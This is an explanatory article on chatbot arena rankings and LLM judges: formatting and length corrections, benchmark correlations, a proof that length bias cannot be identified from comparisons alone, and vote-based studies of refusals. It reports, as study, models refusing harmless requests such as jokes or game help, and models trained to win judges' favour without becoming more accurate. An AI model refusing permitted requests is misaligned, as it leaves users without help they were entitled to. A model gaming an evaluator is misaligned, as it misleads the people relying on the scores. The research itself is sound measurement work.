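Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the arena ranking with scores from seven benchmarks that don't depend on arena votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. The others cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), mixed questions (LiveBench), abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and programming (SciCode and Aider Polyglot). They included a model in a comparison only if the arena and the benchmark had tested the same version of it, and they computed the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and each ranking.

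| Benchmark | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Change from raw (95% interval) | Fully adjusted | Models matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) | 0.635 | 38 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) | 0.664 | 32 |
| FrontierMath | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 | 13 |
| LiveBench | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) | 0.358 | 17 |
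| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) | 0.303 | 10 |
| SciCode | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) | 0.336 | 12 |
| Aider Polyglot | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) | 0.539 | 10 |

The formatting-adjusted ranking does slightly worse than the raw one on all seven, but every interval includes zero. The seven results aren't independent, because the same two rankings and many of the same models appear in every row, so together they are not much stronger evidence than the best one alone. If they were independent, the probability of all seven pointing in the same direction by chance would be about 1 in 64.

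On the two benchmarks with the most matches, the intervals make it unlikely that formatting control improves the correlation by more than about 0.05. For the full adjustment, the interval runs from −0.199 to 0.005 on the Epoch index and from −0.223 to 0.011 on GPQA Diamond, so any improvement is probably tiny and a loss is more likely. The other five benchmarks have between 10 and 17 models each, too few to rule out a sizeable change in either direction.

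A lower correlation with the benchmarks wouldn't prove that controlling for formatting is a mistake. On Compar:IA, models that use more formatting also have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). If more capable models also format more heavily, a pure bias towards bold text would raise the ranking's correlation with a benchmark, and removing that bias would lower it. The benchmarks also measure only part of what people want from a chatbot. A model could deserve a higher rank for clear explanations or tact without scoring better on graduate-level science questions.

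#### The models left out

The Epoch index comparison covers only 38 of the 116 models, and it lacks GPT-5.3, Mistral Medium 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It therefore can't show whether the two largest moves on the public leaderboard were improvements.

The absence of a single model could affect this comparison. In the research data, formatting control moved GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th of 116, roughly equivalent to moving from 15th to 9th in a list of 39. If the Epoch index had included GPT-5.3 and ranked it first, the adjusted ranking's correlation would have improved by about 0.013 relative to the raw ranking's, nearly cancelling the fall of 0.014.

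The index covers two of the models on the public leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.90 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 140.33, yet the arena ranks Flash higher both with and without the control, and the control widens the gap from 10 places to 15. The public control also doesn't exactly match either adjustment in the test, since it covers length, which the formatting adjustment omits, but not vocabulary, which the full adjustment includes.

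Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with Arena's, which reflect preferences rather than ability. Formatting control raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.072, though again every interval includes zero. The full adjustment lowered it in all four. Controlling for French voters' response to formatting may make Compar:IA's rankings a little more like another arena's without making them a better guide to ability.

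### Other comparisons of raw and adjusted rankings

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found more support for style control. They compared 23 models' rankings on Chatbot Arena with their results on two benchmarks that have checkable answers. MixEval-Hard consists of questions chosen to resemble real users' queries, and IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues measured how far each of the ten agent-trained chatbots closed the gap between the untrained base model and NVIDIA's chatbot, taking the median over 12 benchmarks.

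| Arena and ability measure | Models | Raw | Style-controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena, MixEval-Hard | 23 | 0.727 | 0.816 |
| Chatbot Arena, IFEval (lenient marking) | 23 | 0.893 | 0.919 |
| Chatbot Arena, IFEval (strict marking) | 23 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| RSI Arena, progress on 12 benchmarks | 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The rise in correlation on MixEval-Hard is the best result for style control in these tests, but it has no confidence interval and may depend on very few models. Among 23 models, correcting the rank of a single model that was 13 places off would raise the correlation by about as much. On IFEval, whether style control improves the correlation depends on how strictly the program marks responses.

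Results for the same 23 models also cast some doubt on AlpacaEval's length control. It had raised agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 on an older set of models, but on these 23 it slightly lowered agreement, from 0.839 to 0.815 with the raw arena ranking and from 0.761 to 0.746 with the style-controlled one.

In RSI Arena, style control hardly changed how well the ratings matched the benchmarks. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. The correlation with raw human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench, 0.77 for GPQA Diamond and 0.10 for the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The chatbot trained by Muse Spark 1.3, for example, had the best AIME score of the ten but came eighth with voters, because it reasoned at such length that people often got a short or forced final answer. WildBench uses an LLM judge to score chat answers, so its close match with human voters may partly reflect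 a shared preference for long answers.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.86 between Chatbot Arena ratings and models' average task scores, but a narrow group of tasks accounts for most of it. When rankings are compared with benchmark scores, "ability" therefore means whichever skills the benchmarks happen to test, and a different selection could change which ranking looks better.

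### Questions with a right answer

A more direct test is to have a judge compare answers to questions without seeing the known correct answers. Remeli and Hardt did this with five benchmarks in *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026). For MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, they removed the answer options and had 12 models answer 492 questions in their own words. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b judged the answers in pairs, and the researchers ranked the 12 models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its 30,000 verdicts.

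That ranking put only four of the 66 possible pairs of models in a different order from the accuracy ranking. On three of the other benchmarks, 7% to 9% of pairs were in the wrong order, and on the remaining one, SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, 20% were. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself, so even that result is respectable, though two other weak judges did much worse.

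Remeli and Hardt then added length, headers, bold and lists to the fit, as in style control. The ranking's agreement with accuracy improved slightly on some benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and otherwise hardly changed. The small effect is surprising because both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of the comparisons, so correctness couldn't decide the outcome and appearance could easily have done so. When Remeli and Hardt kept only those comparisons, the ranking still put 84% of model pairs in the same order as accuracy.

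Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to a surface flaw they call echo, in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its answer. When two answers were both right or both wrong, OpenAI's o3 picked the first 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when they added repetition to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect. Weaker models echo more, so a judge that penalizes echo tends to favour the more accurate model even when both answers are right or both are wrong.

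Presentation can therefore carry information about ability, so removing it might make a ranking worse. But echo is a helpful clue mainly when some models are weak. The smallest model in the pool, Qwen3 0.6B, echoed in 98% of its answers on one benchmark and GPT-4o in none, so echo wouldn't help separate two leading chatbots. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which answer was more likely to be correct, whereas arena visitors can vote for whichever answer they like. They also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although putting them back on one benchmark lowered agreement only slightly.

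*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, was much less favourable to LLM judges. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard, a test with an LLM judge, correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. Chatbot Arena's human votes did somewhat better, at 0.65 and 0.68. Correlations are usually lower among models of similar strength, which may explain part of the difference from Remeli and Hardt's results for a wide mix of models.

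Feuer and colleagues also altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each answer cut the model's score by 13%, while a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. In another of their comparisons, preference training raised a small model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8 while its score on knowledge tests fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Training a model toward what judges like can thus raise its score without making its answers more accurate. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons. The case for a correction is strongest for such models, but the correction helps only if it includes the features that training has exaggerated.

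### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and explain what the adjustment removes. This fits the evidence, since no test here shows that either ranking is generally more accurate. Readers can also see how much a model's position depends on presentation by comparing its two ranks. A buyer who sees Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 2nd on one list and 28th on the other has reason to try it before relying on either.

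A model's rank can stay the same after adjustment and still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was fourth on both lists, which means only that its place doesn't depend on the measured features. The adjusted ranking also depends on which features are included. GPT-5.3 gains 18 places from formatting control and 43 from the full adjustment. An arena that chose its features after seeing the results could therefore justify quite different lists, so Zilinskas and colleagues want arenas to specify the adjustments in advance.

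Publishing both raw and adjusted rankings also lets developers advertise whichever places their models higher, and most visitors will look only at the one shown first. Compar:IA and Arena both show the adjusted ranking by default, although the raw ranking is more useful to someone choosing a chatbot to use unmodified.

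## What votes alone cannot separate, and designs that can

Benchmarks can show whether a ranking tracks the skills they test, but not what a style-controlled score estimates. Zilinskas and colleagues note this gap in Arena's original work on style. Controlling for style changed the ranking, but the study couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of a good answer. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure, and the rest is an algebraic problem that more votes don't help solve.

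### Confounders and mediators

A confounder affects both which model gets tested and which model wins. Suppose a site runs most of model A's battles among programmers, who like short answers. A's rating then depends partly on its audience. Correcting for the audience moves the rating towards the one A would have had if the site had assigned models to voters at random.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. For example, the site picks a model, the model writes a long answer, and the length sways the voter. Random assignment doesn't remove this influence, because the model produces the length after it is assigned. Holding length fixed therefore removes part of the model's effect on the vote.

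Researchers often use "confounder" and "mediator" loosely. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, adds length, headers, lists, bold text and citations to its Bradley–Terry fit. It calls them confounders, although the models produce all five. Dubois and colleagues also call length a confounder in places, but their regression for AlpacaEval treats it as a mediator. The regression estimates a direct effect, the difference between two models that remains when their answers are equally long. The raw win rate measures the total effect, which includes whatever a model gains or loses through its length.

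Neither figure measures "true quality". The direct effect describes a hypothetical version of the model that writes as it does now but at its rival's length. A real model told to write less has to choose what to leave out, and the regression can't show whether it would choose well. Dubois and colleagues list this among their limitations, as a simplifying assumption that the reader wants a comparison at equal length.

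### When presentation is part of quality

One argument for adjusting is that formatting can sway LLM judges far more than it sways people. Soumik had people and five LLM judges compare the same pairs of answers, one in Markdown and one plain. People chose the Markdown version 57% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. On the rating scale, Markdown added about 49 points when people judged and between 173 and 604 points when those four LLMs did. An effect that large also gives developers an easy way to climb a ranking, as length did on AlpacaEval.

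The argument against adjusting for layout is that it, like completeness, can help readers. Someone replacing a tap washer is better off with numbered steps than with one dense paragraph. Even Soumik's 57% may reflect a small real benefit. If the aim is to predict human votes, a correction should bring a judge down to 57%, not 50%.

A difference that looks like style can also turn out to be content. The LLM judge in *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, seemed to favour ideas from models over ideas from people. To test whether style explained this, the researchers had Grok-4.1-fast rewrite 50 answers, keeping every idea but making the human answers polished and machine-like and the machine answers casual and human-like. The two groups' average scores rose by only 0.40 and 0.52 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Fifty answers are too few to rule out a style effect, but correcting for style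 here might well have removed a difference in ideas.

The relevant figure depends on the intended use. The total effect, like the raw ranking, suits anyone who will use a chatbot unmodified. A company building a voice assistant needs to know how the models compare without bold type. The direct effect is more relevant to a developer who rewrites every answer to fit a house template. Neither kind of vote-based score directly measures which model makes fewer factual mistakes, so answering that question requires a test with known answers.

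### Two explanations for the same 62%

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that an evaluator who decides length shouldn't count can't always remove its effect using comparisons alone.

A judge compares a long answer, A, with a short answer, B. A has a quality of 1, and the judge adds a bonus of 1 for its length. B has a quality of 1.5 and gets no bonus. The totals are 2 and 1.5, so A's log-odds of winning are 0.5 and it wins 62% of the time. But A would also win 62% of the time if its quality were 2 and the judge had no length bias.

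| Explanation | A's quality | A's length bonus | B's quality | A's chance of winning | Better answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Judge likes length | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% | B |
| Judge ignores length | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 62% | A |
| Judge dislikes length | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 62% | A |

Adding a third answer doesn't help. Against a short answer with a quality of 0.5, A wins 82% of the time in every row, because A's total is always 2.

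The general proof is just as short. Give each answer i a quality θᵢ and a fixed feature xᵢ, such as 1 for long and 0 for short. Let c be the judge's bonus for the feature and κ its preference for the answer shown first:

log-odds(a beats b) = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

For any number δ, adding δxᵢ to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted win rate the same, because the difference in quality changes by δ(xₐ − x_b) and the bias term changes by the opposite amount. In the table, setting δ to 1 turns the first row into the second. So c is not identified, meaning that votes alone cannot determine it. The position effect κ is identified because the tester can swap the order of the answers, while an answer's length stays the same in every comparison.

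Xu and colleagues checked this on real verdicts by fixing c at different values and refitting everything else. In all 48 sets of answers, the fit was exactly as good at every value of c, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. These checks confirm the algebra, but they could hardly have contradicted it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is not new, since psychometricians have long dealt with the same problem. They object that people who correct LLM judges report c as if they had measured it.

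#### Where the number comes from

Software will still produce a value for c if the fit includes a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. A common choice pulls all the qualities and the bonus towards zero. The fit then picks one of the equally good explanations, and Xu and colleagues derive which one:

ĉ = λN × Cov(φ, x) / (λN × Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here φ is an answer's apparent quality (its quality plus any bonus), N is the number of answers, and λ and τ set the strength of the prior. With the settings in their main experiment (N = 30, λ = 1, 1/τ² = 0.1) and half the answers long, ĉ is 99% of the average gap in apparent quality between long and short answers, so the correction treats almost the whole gap as bias. This is right if long answers are no better than short ones on average, but otherwise it subtracts real quality.

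### How far the proof reaches

The proof applies when every answer has its own quality score and a fixed feature. An arena instead gives one score to each model, whose answers vary from battle to battle in length and in whether they refuse the request. The variation in length lets style control estimate a length coefficient.

The estimate can still mislead because, as in LMSYS's reasoning example, longer answers may also be better ones. Suppose voters don't care about length itself, but a model's longer answers contain useful detail that adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning for each standard deviation of length. The fitted length coefficient will be 0.25, and style control will deduct 43 rating points from a model whose answers are always one standard deviation longer than its rivals', even if all the extra length is useful. The coefficient can also be too low if models ramble on questions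 they can't answer, which makes their longest answers their worst. More votes make the coefficient more precise but don't show which of these is happening.

When a feature never varies within a model, votes alone cannot separate the feature's effect from the model's strength. Adding "friendly ending" to the Bradley–Terry fit wouldn't correct the rating of model X from the first worked example, because X's strength and the bonus for its ending always appear together. If several models always use such an ending, the fit can raise the bonus and lower all their strengths by the same amount without changing its predictions.

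### Fifteen judges and the Moon

To find out when a correction helps, Xu and colleagues built answers of known quality. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made of six true or false statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They expanded about half of the overviews with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no facts, keeping expansion almost unrelated to quality. Each pool had 30 overviews, exactly five of them completely correct. Fifteen LLM judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how many of the five correct overviews ranked in the top five.

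| Judge | Estimated bonus for empty clauses (log-odds) | Correct overviews found, uncorrected | Correct overviews found, corrected | Pools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 1.45 | 64% | 86% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | 60% | 87% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 80% | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% | 76% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
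| Phi-4 | 0.34 | 86% | 92% | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 8% | 5 |

The correction helped the five cheap but reasonably competent judges at the top by 20 to 32 percentage points, with an average of 24. The gains are statistically significant for Llama and Qwen individually and for the five judges as a group. Claude Haiku's loss was one overview out of fifteen. DeepSeek-Coder's scores barely varied with quality, so the correction had nothing to recover. A much simpler method, which subtracts the part of each score that length predicts, did as well as the full model on the biased judges.

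Seven strong judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, found all five correct overviews without any correction, so correction could not improve their results. Several of these judges saw only one to three pools. They could still be biased. Claude Sonnet's estimated bonus of 0.46 equals about 80 rating points. It did no harm here because a strong judge can easily tell a correct overview from one with a false statement. Leading chatbots have much closer ratings, so such a bias could decide their order.

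#### Where correction hurts

The Moon test favors the length correction because length and quality were unrelated by design. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, correcting for length reduced the share of the best answers found from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence that the correction does harm, because GPT-4's tendency to favor detailed answers influenced which answers counted as best.

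Correcting an unbiased judge also makes the results worse. With a simulated judge that had no bias, the correction lowered the share of top answers found from 86% to 79%, because it treated chance differences between long and short answers as bias.

In further simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between length and true quality rose, and eventually became a loss. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the judge's bias and the number of answers. Testers can't use this as a rule of thumb, because the threshold varies and they would need to know the true quality to calculate the correlation.

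### The same content rendered two ways

One way out is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer. Suppose someone writes a short version of A from the earlier example and keeps its content, and therefore its quality, unchanged. The two explanations of the 62% now make different predictions:

| Comparison | Judge likes length | Judge ignores length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long A against B | 62% | 62% |
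| Short A against B | 38% | 62% |
| Long A against short A | 73% | 50% |

When the long version of A is compared with the short one, the quality terms cancel and the log-odds are c + κ. Showing the pair in both orders separates c from κ.

Xu and colleagues tested this with four openly available judges. They measured in nats (units of natural log-likelihood) how tightly the data constrain c. A value of c at the edge of a 95% interval fits 1.9 nats worse than the best value. With 8 contents in two versions each, the fit varied by 10.8 nats as c moved up to one unit either side of the estimate. With 40 contents, it varied by 172.7 nats. When they reanalysed the same verdicts with a separate quality score for each version, the variation was again zero.

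The extra information therefore comes from knowing that two texts are equally good. In the Moon test they are equally good by construction, since the longer version only adds empty clauses, but it is harder to render an ordinary answer in two ways without making one version better. Paired rendering also doesn't settle whether the judge is wrong to respond to the difference, because a judge may be right to prefer an elaborated version if it is easier to follow.

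### Rewriting style at random

For ordinary answers, researchers usually have another language model change the style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose average score stays the same when such an edit keeps an answer's facts and logic. This definition works only if the edit does keep them. One of the study's edits inserts a plausible academic citation, which a reader could reasonably see as added content, or as a serious fault if the source doesn't exist.

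*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit both answers in a pair. The model weakens or removes a superficial feature in the better answer and adds it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. If a judge then switches to the worse answer, it probably responded to the feature. The test is demanding, but it doesn't show how often the feature decides ordinary comparisons, where the better answer may have it too.

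Rewriting an answer to change one feature can also change others. A model asked to shorten an answer may also fix typos or clumsy sentences, so a comparison with the original mixes the effect of length with the effect of those repairs. In *AGC-Bench*, scores rose slightly whichever way Grok changed the style, as they would if rewriting itself helped a little. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by having a model shorten a long answer and then lengthen it again. It compares the two rewrites, which should share most of the model's unintended changes. Adding the second rewrite considerably changed the estimated effects of length, sentiment and complexity on reward models, so studies that compare a single rewrite with the original may give quite inaccurate estimates. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote answers twice when they tested length.

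An arena could run such an experiment on its own voters. Markdown is the easiest feature to start with, because a site can show an answer as plain text without changing its wording. The site would randomly decide whether to strip the formatting from one of the two answers, so formatting would no longer depend on which model wrote the answer or how good it was. The difference between that answer's win rates with and without formatting would measure the effect of formatting on votes. Detecting an effect of 10 rating points would take roughly 38,000 battles, under 0.5% of the votes on Arena's text ranking. Some visitors would get a less readable answer, which is presumably one reason not to run the experiment permanently.

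*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a related design for long conversations, where comparing two answers side by side is tiring. Two models each write an answer, the site shows one of them at random, and the user rates it. The analysis uses the features of both answers, including the one the user never saw. Among users with similar pairs of answers, chance alone decides which answer each user saw, so the ratings can be compared fairly. But the site randomizes whole answers, which differ in length, layout and content at once, so isolating the effect of length would still require a rewritten version.

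### A few trusted labels

If nobody can control how answers are written, a small set of reliable verdicts can help the tester decide whether to correct the ranking. Xu and colleagues propose a check called a trusted-anchor gate. The tester gets trusted verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a much stronger judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

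They tried this on 60 pools, drawing the trusted pairs 100 times for each. With ten or more labels, the gate never turned on the correction where length was a sign of quality, although with only 60 pools the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The gate often missed pools where correction would have helped. Even with 40 labels, it turned the correction on in only 59% of them, and the judges found 76% of the top answers in those pools, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. Forty labels from a strong judge also cost about ten times as much as having the cheap judge compare the whole pool, though one decision can apply to many similar pools.

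Researchers can also use trusted labels to fit the correction itself. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs with human-checked winners, and in some of them the worse answer is deliberately the more attractive one. On one such set, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, although it was the better one only 13% of the time. A correction for length and format, fitted to the human verdicts, raised the judge's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement hardly changed (94% before, 93% after). This is good evidence that corrections work when fitted to trusted labels, but little evidence that they work when fitted to the judge's verdicts alone.

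The labels have to come from a source that doesn't share the bias. A strong judge that also favors long answers would produce labels that match the uncorrected ranking, so the gate would leave the bias in place.

### Many machine verdicts, some human ones

The remaining designs instead accept human votes as the standard, including whatever people reward in length and layout, and use LLM judges to get more information out of each vote. Even on Arena, human votes are scarce for some rankings. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the top model on Arena's mathematics ranking in October 2026 could plausibly have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

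The basic method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on prompts where people have voted and subtracts it from the judge's result on the other prompts. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B on 70% of 10,000 prompts. People have voted on 200 other prompts of the same kind, and on those the judge prefers A on 72% and people prefer A on 64%. The estimated bias is 8 points, so the corrected win rate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

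How much this helps depends on how often the judge agrees with people on individual pairs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68% of the time. At that rate, the margin of error on the 62% is about 8 points, wider than the 7 points from the 200 human votes alone. Giving the judge less weight fixes this, but the benefit is modest. For two evenly matched models and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the best weight makes the interval 7% narrower than with human votes alone, which is the same improvement as collecting about 16% more human votes.

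#### Empirical Bayes rebiasing

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, get more out of the same data by looking at many pairs of models together. An estimated bias of 8 points from 200 votes is itself very uncertain. If the judge's bias on other pairs is usually smaller, some of those 8 points are probably noise, and subtracting all of them overcorrects. The method therefore subtracts only a share of the estimated bias. When the biases follow a normal distribution around zero, that share is

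A / (A + τ²)

where A is the variance of the true biases across pairs and τ² is the variance of the error in this pair's estimate. If the biases typically run to about 4 points and the error is also about 4 points, the share is 16 / (16 + 16), or one half. The method then subtracts 4 points instead of 8, giving a win rate of 66%, and the margin of error falls from about 8 points to under 6.

Ling and colleagues tested this on 298 pairs of models from Arena, with human votes visible for a fifth of the battles and a reward model as the judge. Intervals based on the judge alone missed the true win rate 65% of the time, when they should have missed it 10% of the time. The rebiased intervals missed it 11% of the time and were about 25% narrower than intervals from the visible human votes. A more flexible version, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, gave even narrower intervals, but they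 missed 15% of the time.

The guarantee holds on average over many pairs and assumes that each pair's bias comes from the same distribution. A model trained to appeal to the judge could have a much larger bias than the rest. The method would treat part of that bias as noise and add it back, so it is least reliable for the models most likely to have been trained this way.

#### When human votes run out

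An arena also picks its pairs partly based on earlier votes, which can distort a combined estimate. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each human vote by one divided by the chance that the site would pick that pair. They also set the LLM judge's influence according to how well it predicts people. In simulations with ten models and 10,000 human votes, their method correctly identified the best model in 74% of runs, compared with 52% for human votes alone. But the simulated human votes came from a reward model, which may be easier for LLM judges to predict than real people are.

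They also prove that evaluators must keep collecting human votes. If the chance of showing a pair of models to people shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the normal rate, however many verdicts a fixed judge provides. The exception is a judge that reproduces every individual human vote, which is impossible when people disagree.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of a new model that no person has voted on yet. The method uses old human votes to set the strengths of the older models. It then uses judges' verdicts on those same models to estimate how sensitive each judge is and how it responds to features of the answers, and applies both estimates to the judge's verdicts on the new model. This works only if the features can't fully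 account for the strength differences between the older models. If they could, the problem of the two explanations would return. The new model's answers must also resemble answers the judge has already seen, and the judge must not react to anything in them that the features leave out.

Old human votes also limit the precision. As in *OSCAR*, judges' verdicts do not determine the scale of the strengths, and here only human votes can. More judge verdicts reduce the other uncertainty but not the uncertainty about the scale.

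Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 20 Chatbot Arena models, treating each in turn as new. Its rankings differed from the human rankings by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative. Its estimates of model strength were typically off by about 32 rating points, compared with 50 for simply pooling human and machine votes. That is accurate enough to tell a strong new model from a mediocre one on release day, but not to order the top ten of Arena's text ranking. The 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the human-based score for only 14 of the 20 models.

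## Refusals and how they are worded

A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and visitors judge it in a battle like any other answer. If one model writes a page and the other writes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," the page usually wins even if it is mediocre, because it gives the visitor something to use. The Bradley–Terry fit then lowers the refusing model's strength as it would for a bad answer.

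Most models refuse some prompts and answer others, so analysts can use votes to estimate how much refusing lowers a model's chance of winning. It is harder to decide whether a ranking should correct for this effect, because refusing is sometimes the right response.

### How refusals fare in votes

The main evidence comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena battles, each with one prompt and two answers. Pasch classed a refusal as ethical if the model declined because the request was harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and as technical if it declined because it lacked some ability or information, such as live gold prices. Refusals that gave both reasons counted as ethical. A disclaimer raises the same kinds of concern but then attempts the task. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to label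 the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on answers kept aside for testing.

The last column of the table counts a tie as half a win, as Arena does.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52.0% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
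| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

These figures include battles in which the other model also refused or added a disclaimer. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and ethical disclaimers 27%. Ethical disclaimers still do slightly better overall than ordinary answers in the table, probably because of prompts that the other model refused outright.

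Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limitation but take an ethical one as a judgement on themselves. The votes don't include reasons, though, and the two kinds of refusal are also compared with different kinds of answers. When one model refuses to give today's gold price because it can't look it up, a competing model without live data can give only an old or invented price, so the refusal is compared with a weaker answer.

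Pasch also ran the prompts that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation service, which flags requests involving violence, hate, crime and similar subjects. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and requests for help with cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of battles and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged ones.

Pasch concludes that voters penalise a refusal less when the request is clearly inappropriate. But both models are also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, which gives the voter little reason to prefer either. On prompts about illicit activity, 51% of the battles ended in a tie. The breakdown doesn't separate battles by what the other model did, so it can't show how much of the smaller penalty comes from voters approving of the refusal.

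### The cost in rating points

Suppose two models are equally good, but one makes ethical refusals on 3 more prompts in every 100. If only wins count, each refusal lowers its chance of winning by 36 − 8 = 28 percentage points, so its overall win rate falls by 0.03 × 28, or about 0.8 points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the model's rating falls by roughly 6 points.

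When ties count as half a win, the win rate of ethical refusals is 23 percentage points below that of ordinary answers, and the loss is about 5 rating points. In Pasch's regressions, which control for the competing models, the length of both answers and whether the opponent refused, the gap is 35 percentage points. That gap would raise the loss to about 7 rating points, which equals the difference between first and second place on Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026.

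The penalty for refusing also depends on what people ask. In the next table, one model refuses 60% of risky prompts and its rivals refuse 10%, so it makes one extra refusal for every two risky prompts. Each extra refusal carries a penalty of 23 percentage points.

| Risky prompts | Extra refusals per 100 prompts | Fall in win rate (percentage points) | Rating points lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
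| 6% | 3 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 50% | 25 | 5.8 | 40 |

The model behaves identically in every row. Its caution would barely affect its rating on a site for office workers, but it could drop many places on one that attracts people who like testing a chatbot's limits. The calculation assumes that voters penalize every refusal equally, which is unlikely given the difference between flagged and unflagged prompts. Pasch's votes also predate 2025, and both the wording of refusals and voters' patience with them may have changed since.

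### LLM judges and ethical refusals

In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same pairs of answers to two LLM judges. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B did, compared with 8% when users judged. Pasch calls this difference a moderation bias.

Those win rates exaggerate the difference, because people call far more ties than the judges do. Ethical refusals lost 51% of their battles with users and 50% with GPT-4o. What changed was the share of ties, which fell from 41% to 19%, and almost all of the difference became wins. Counting ties as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

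| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

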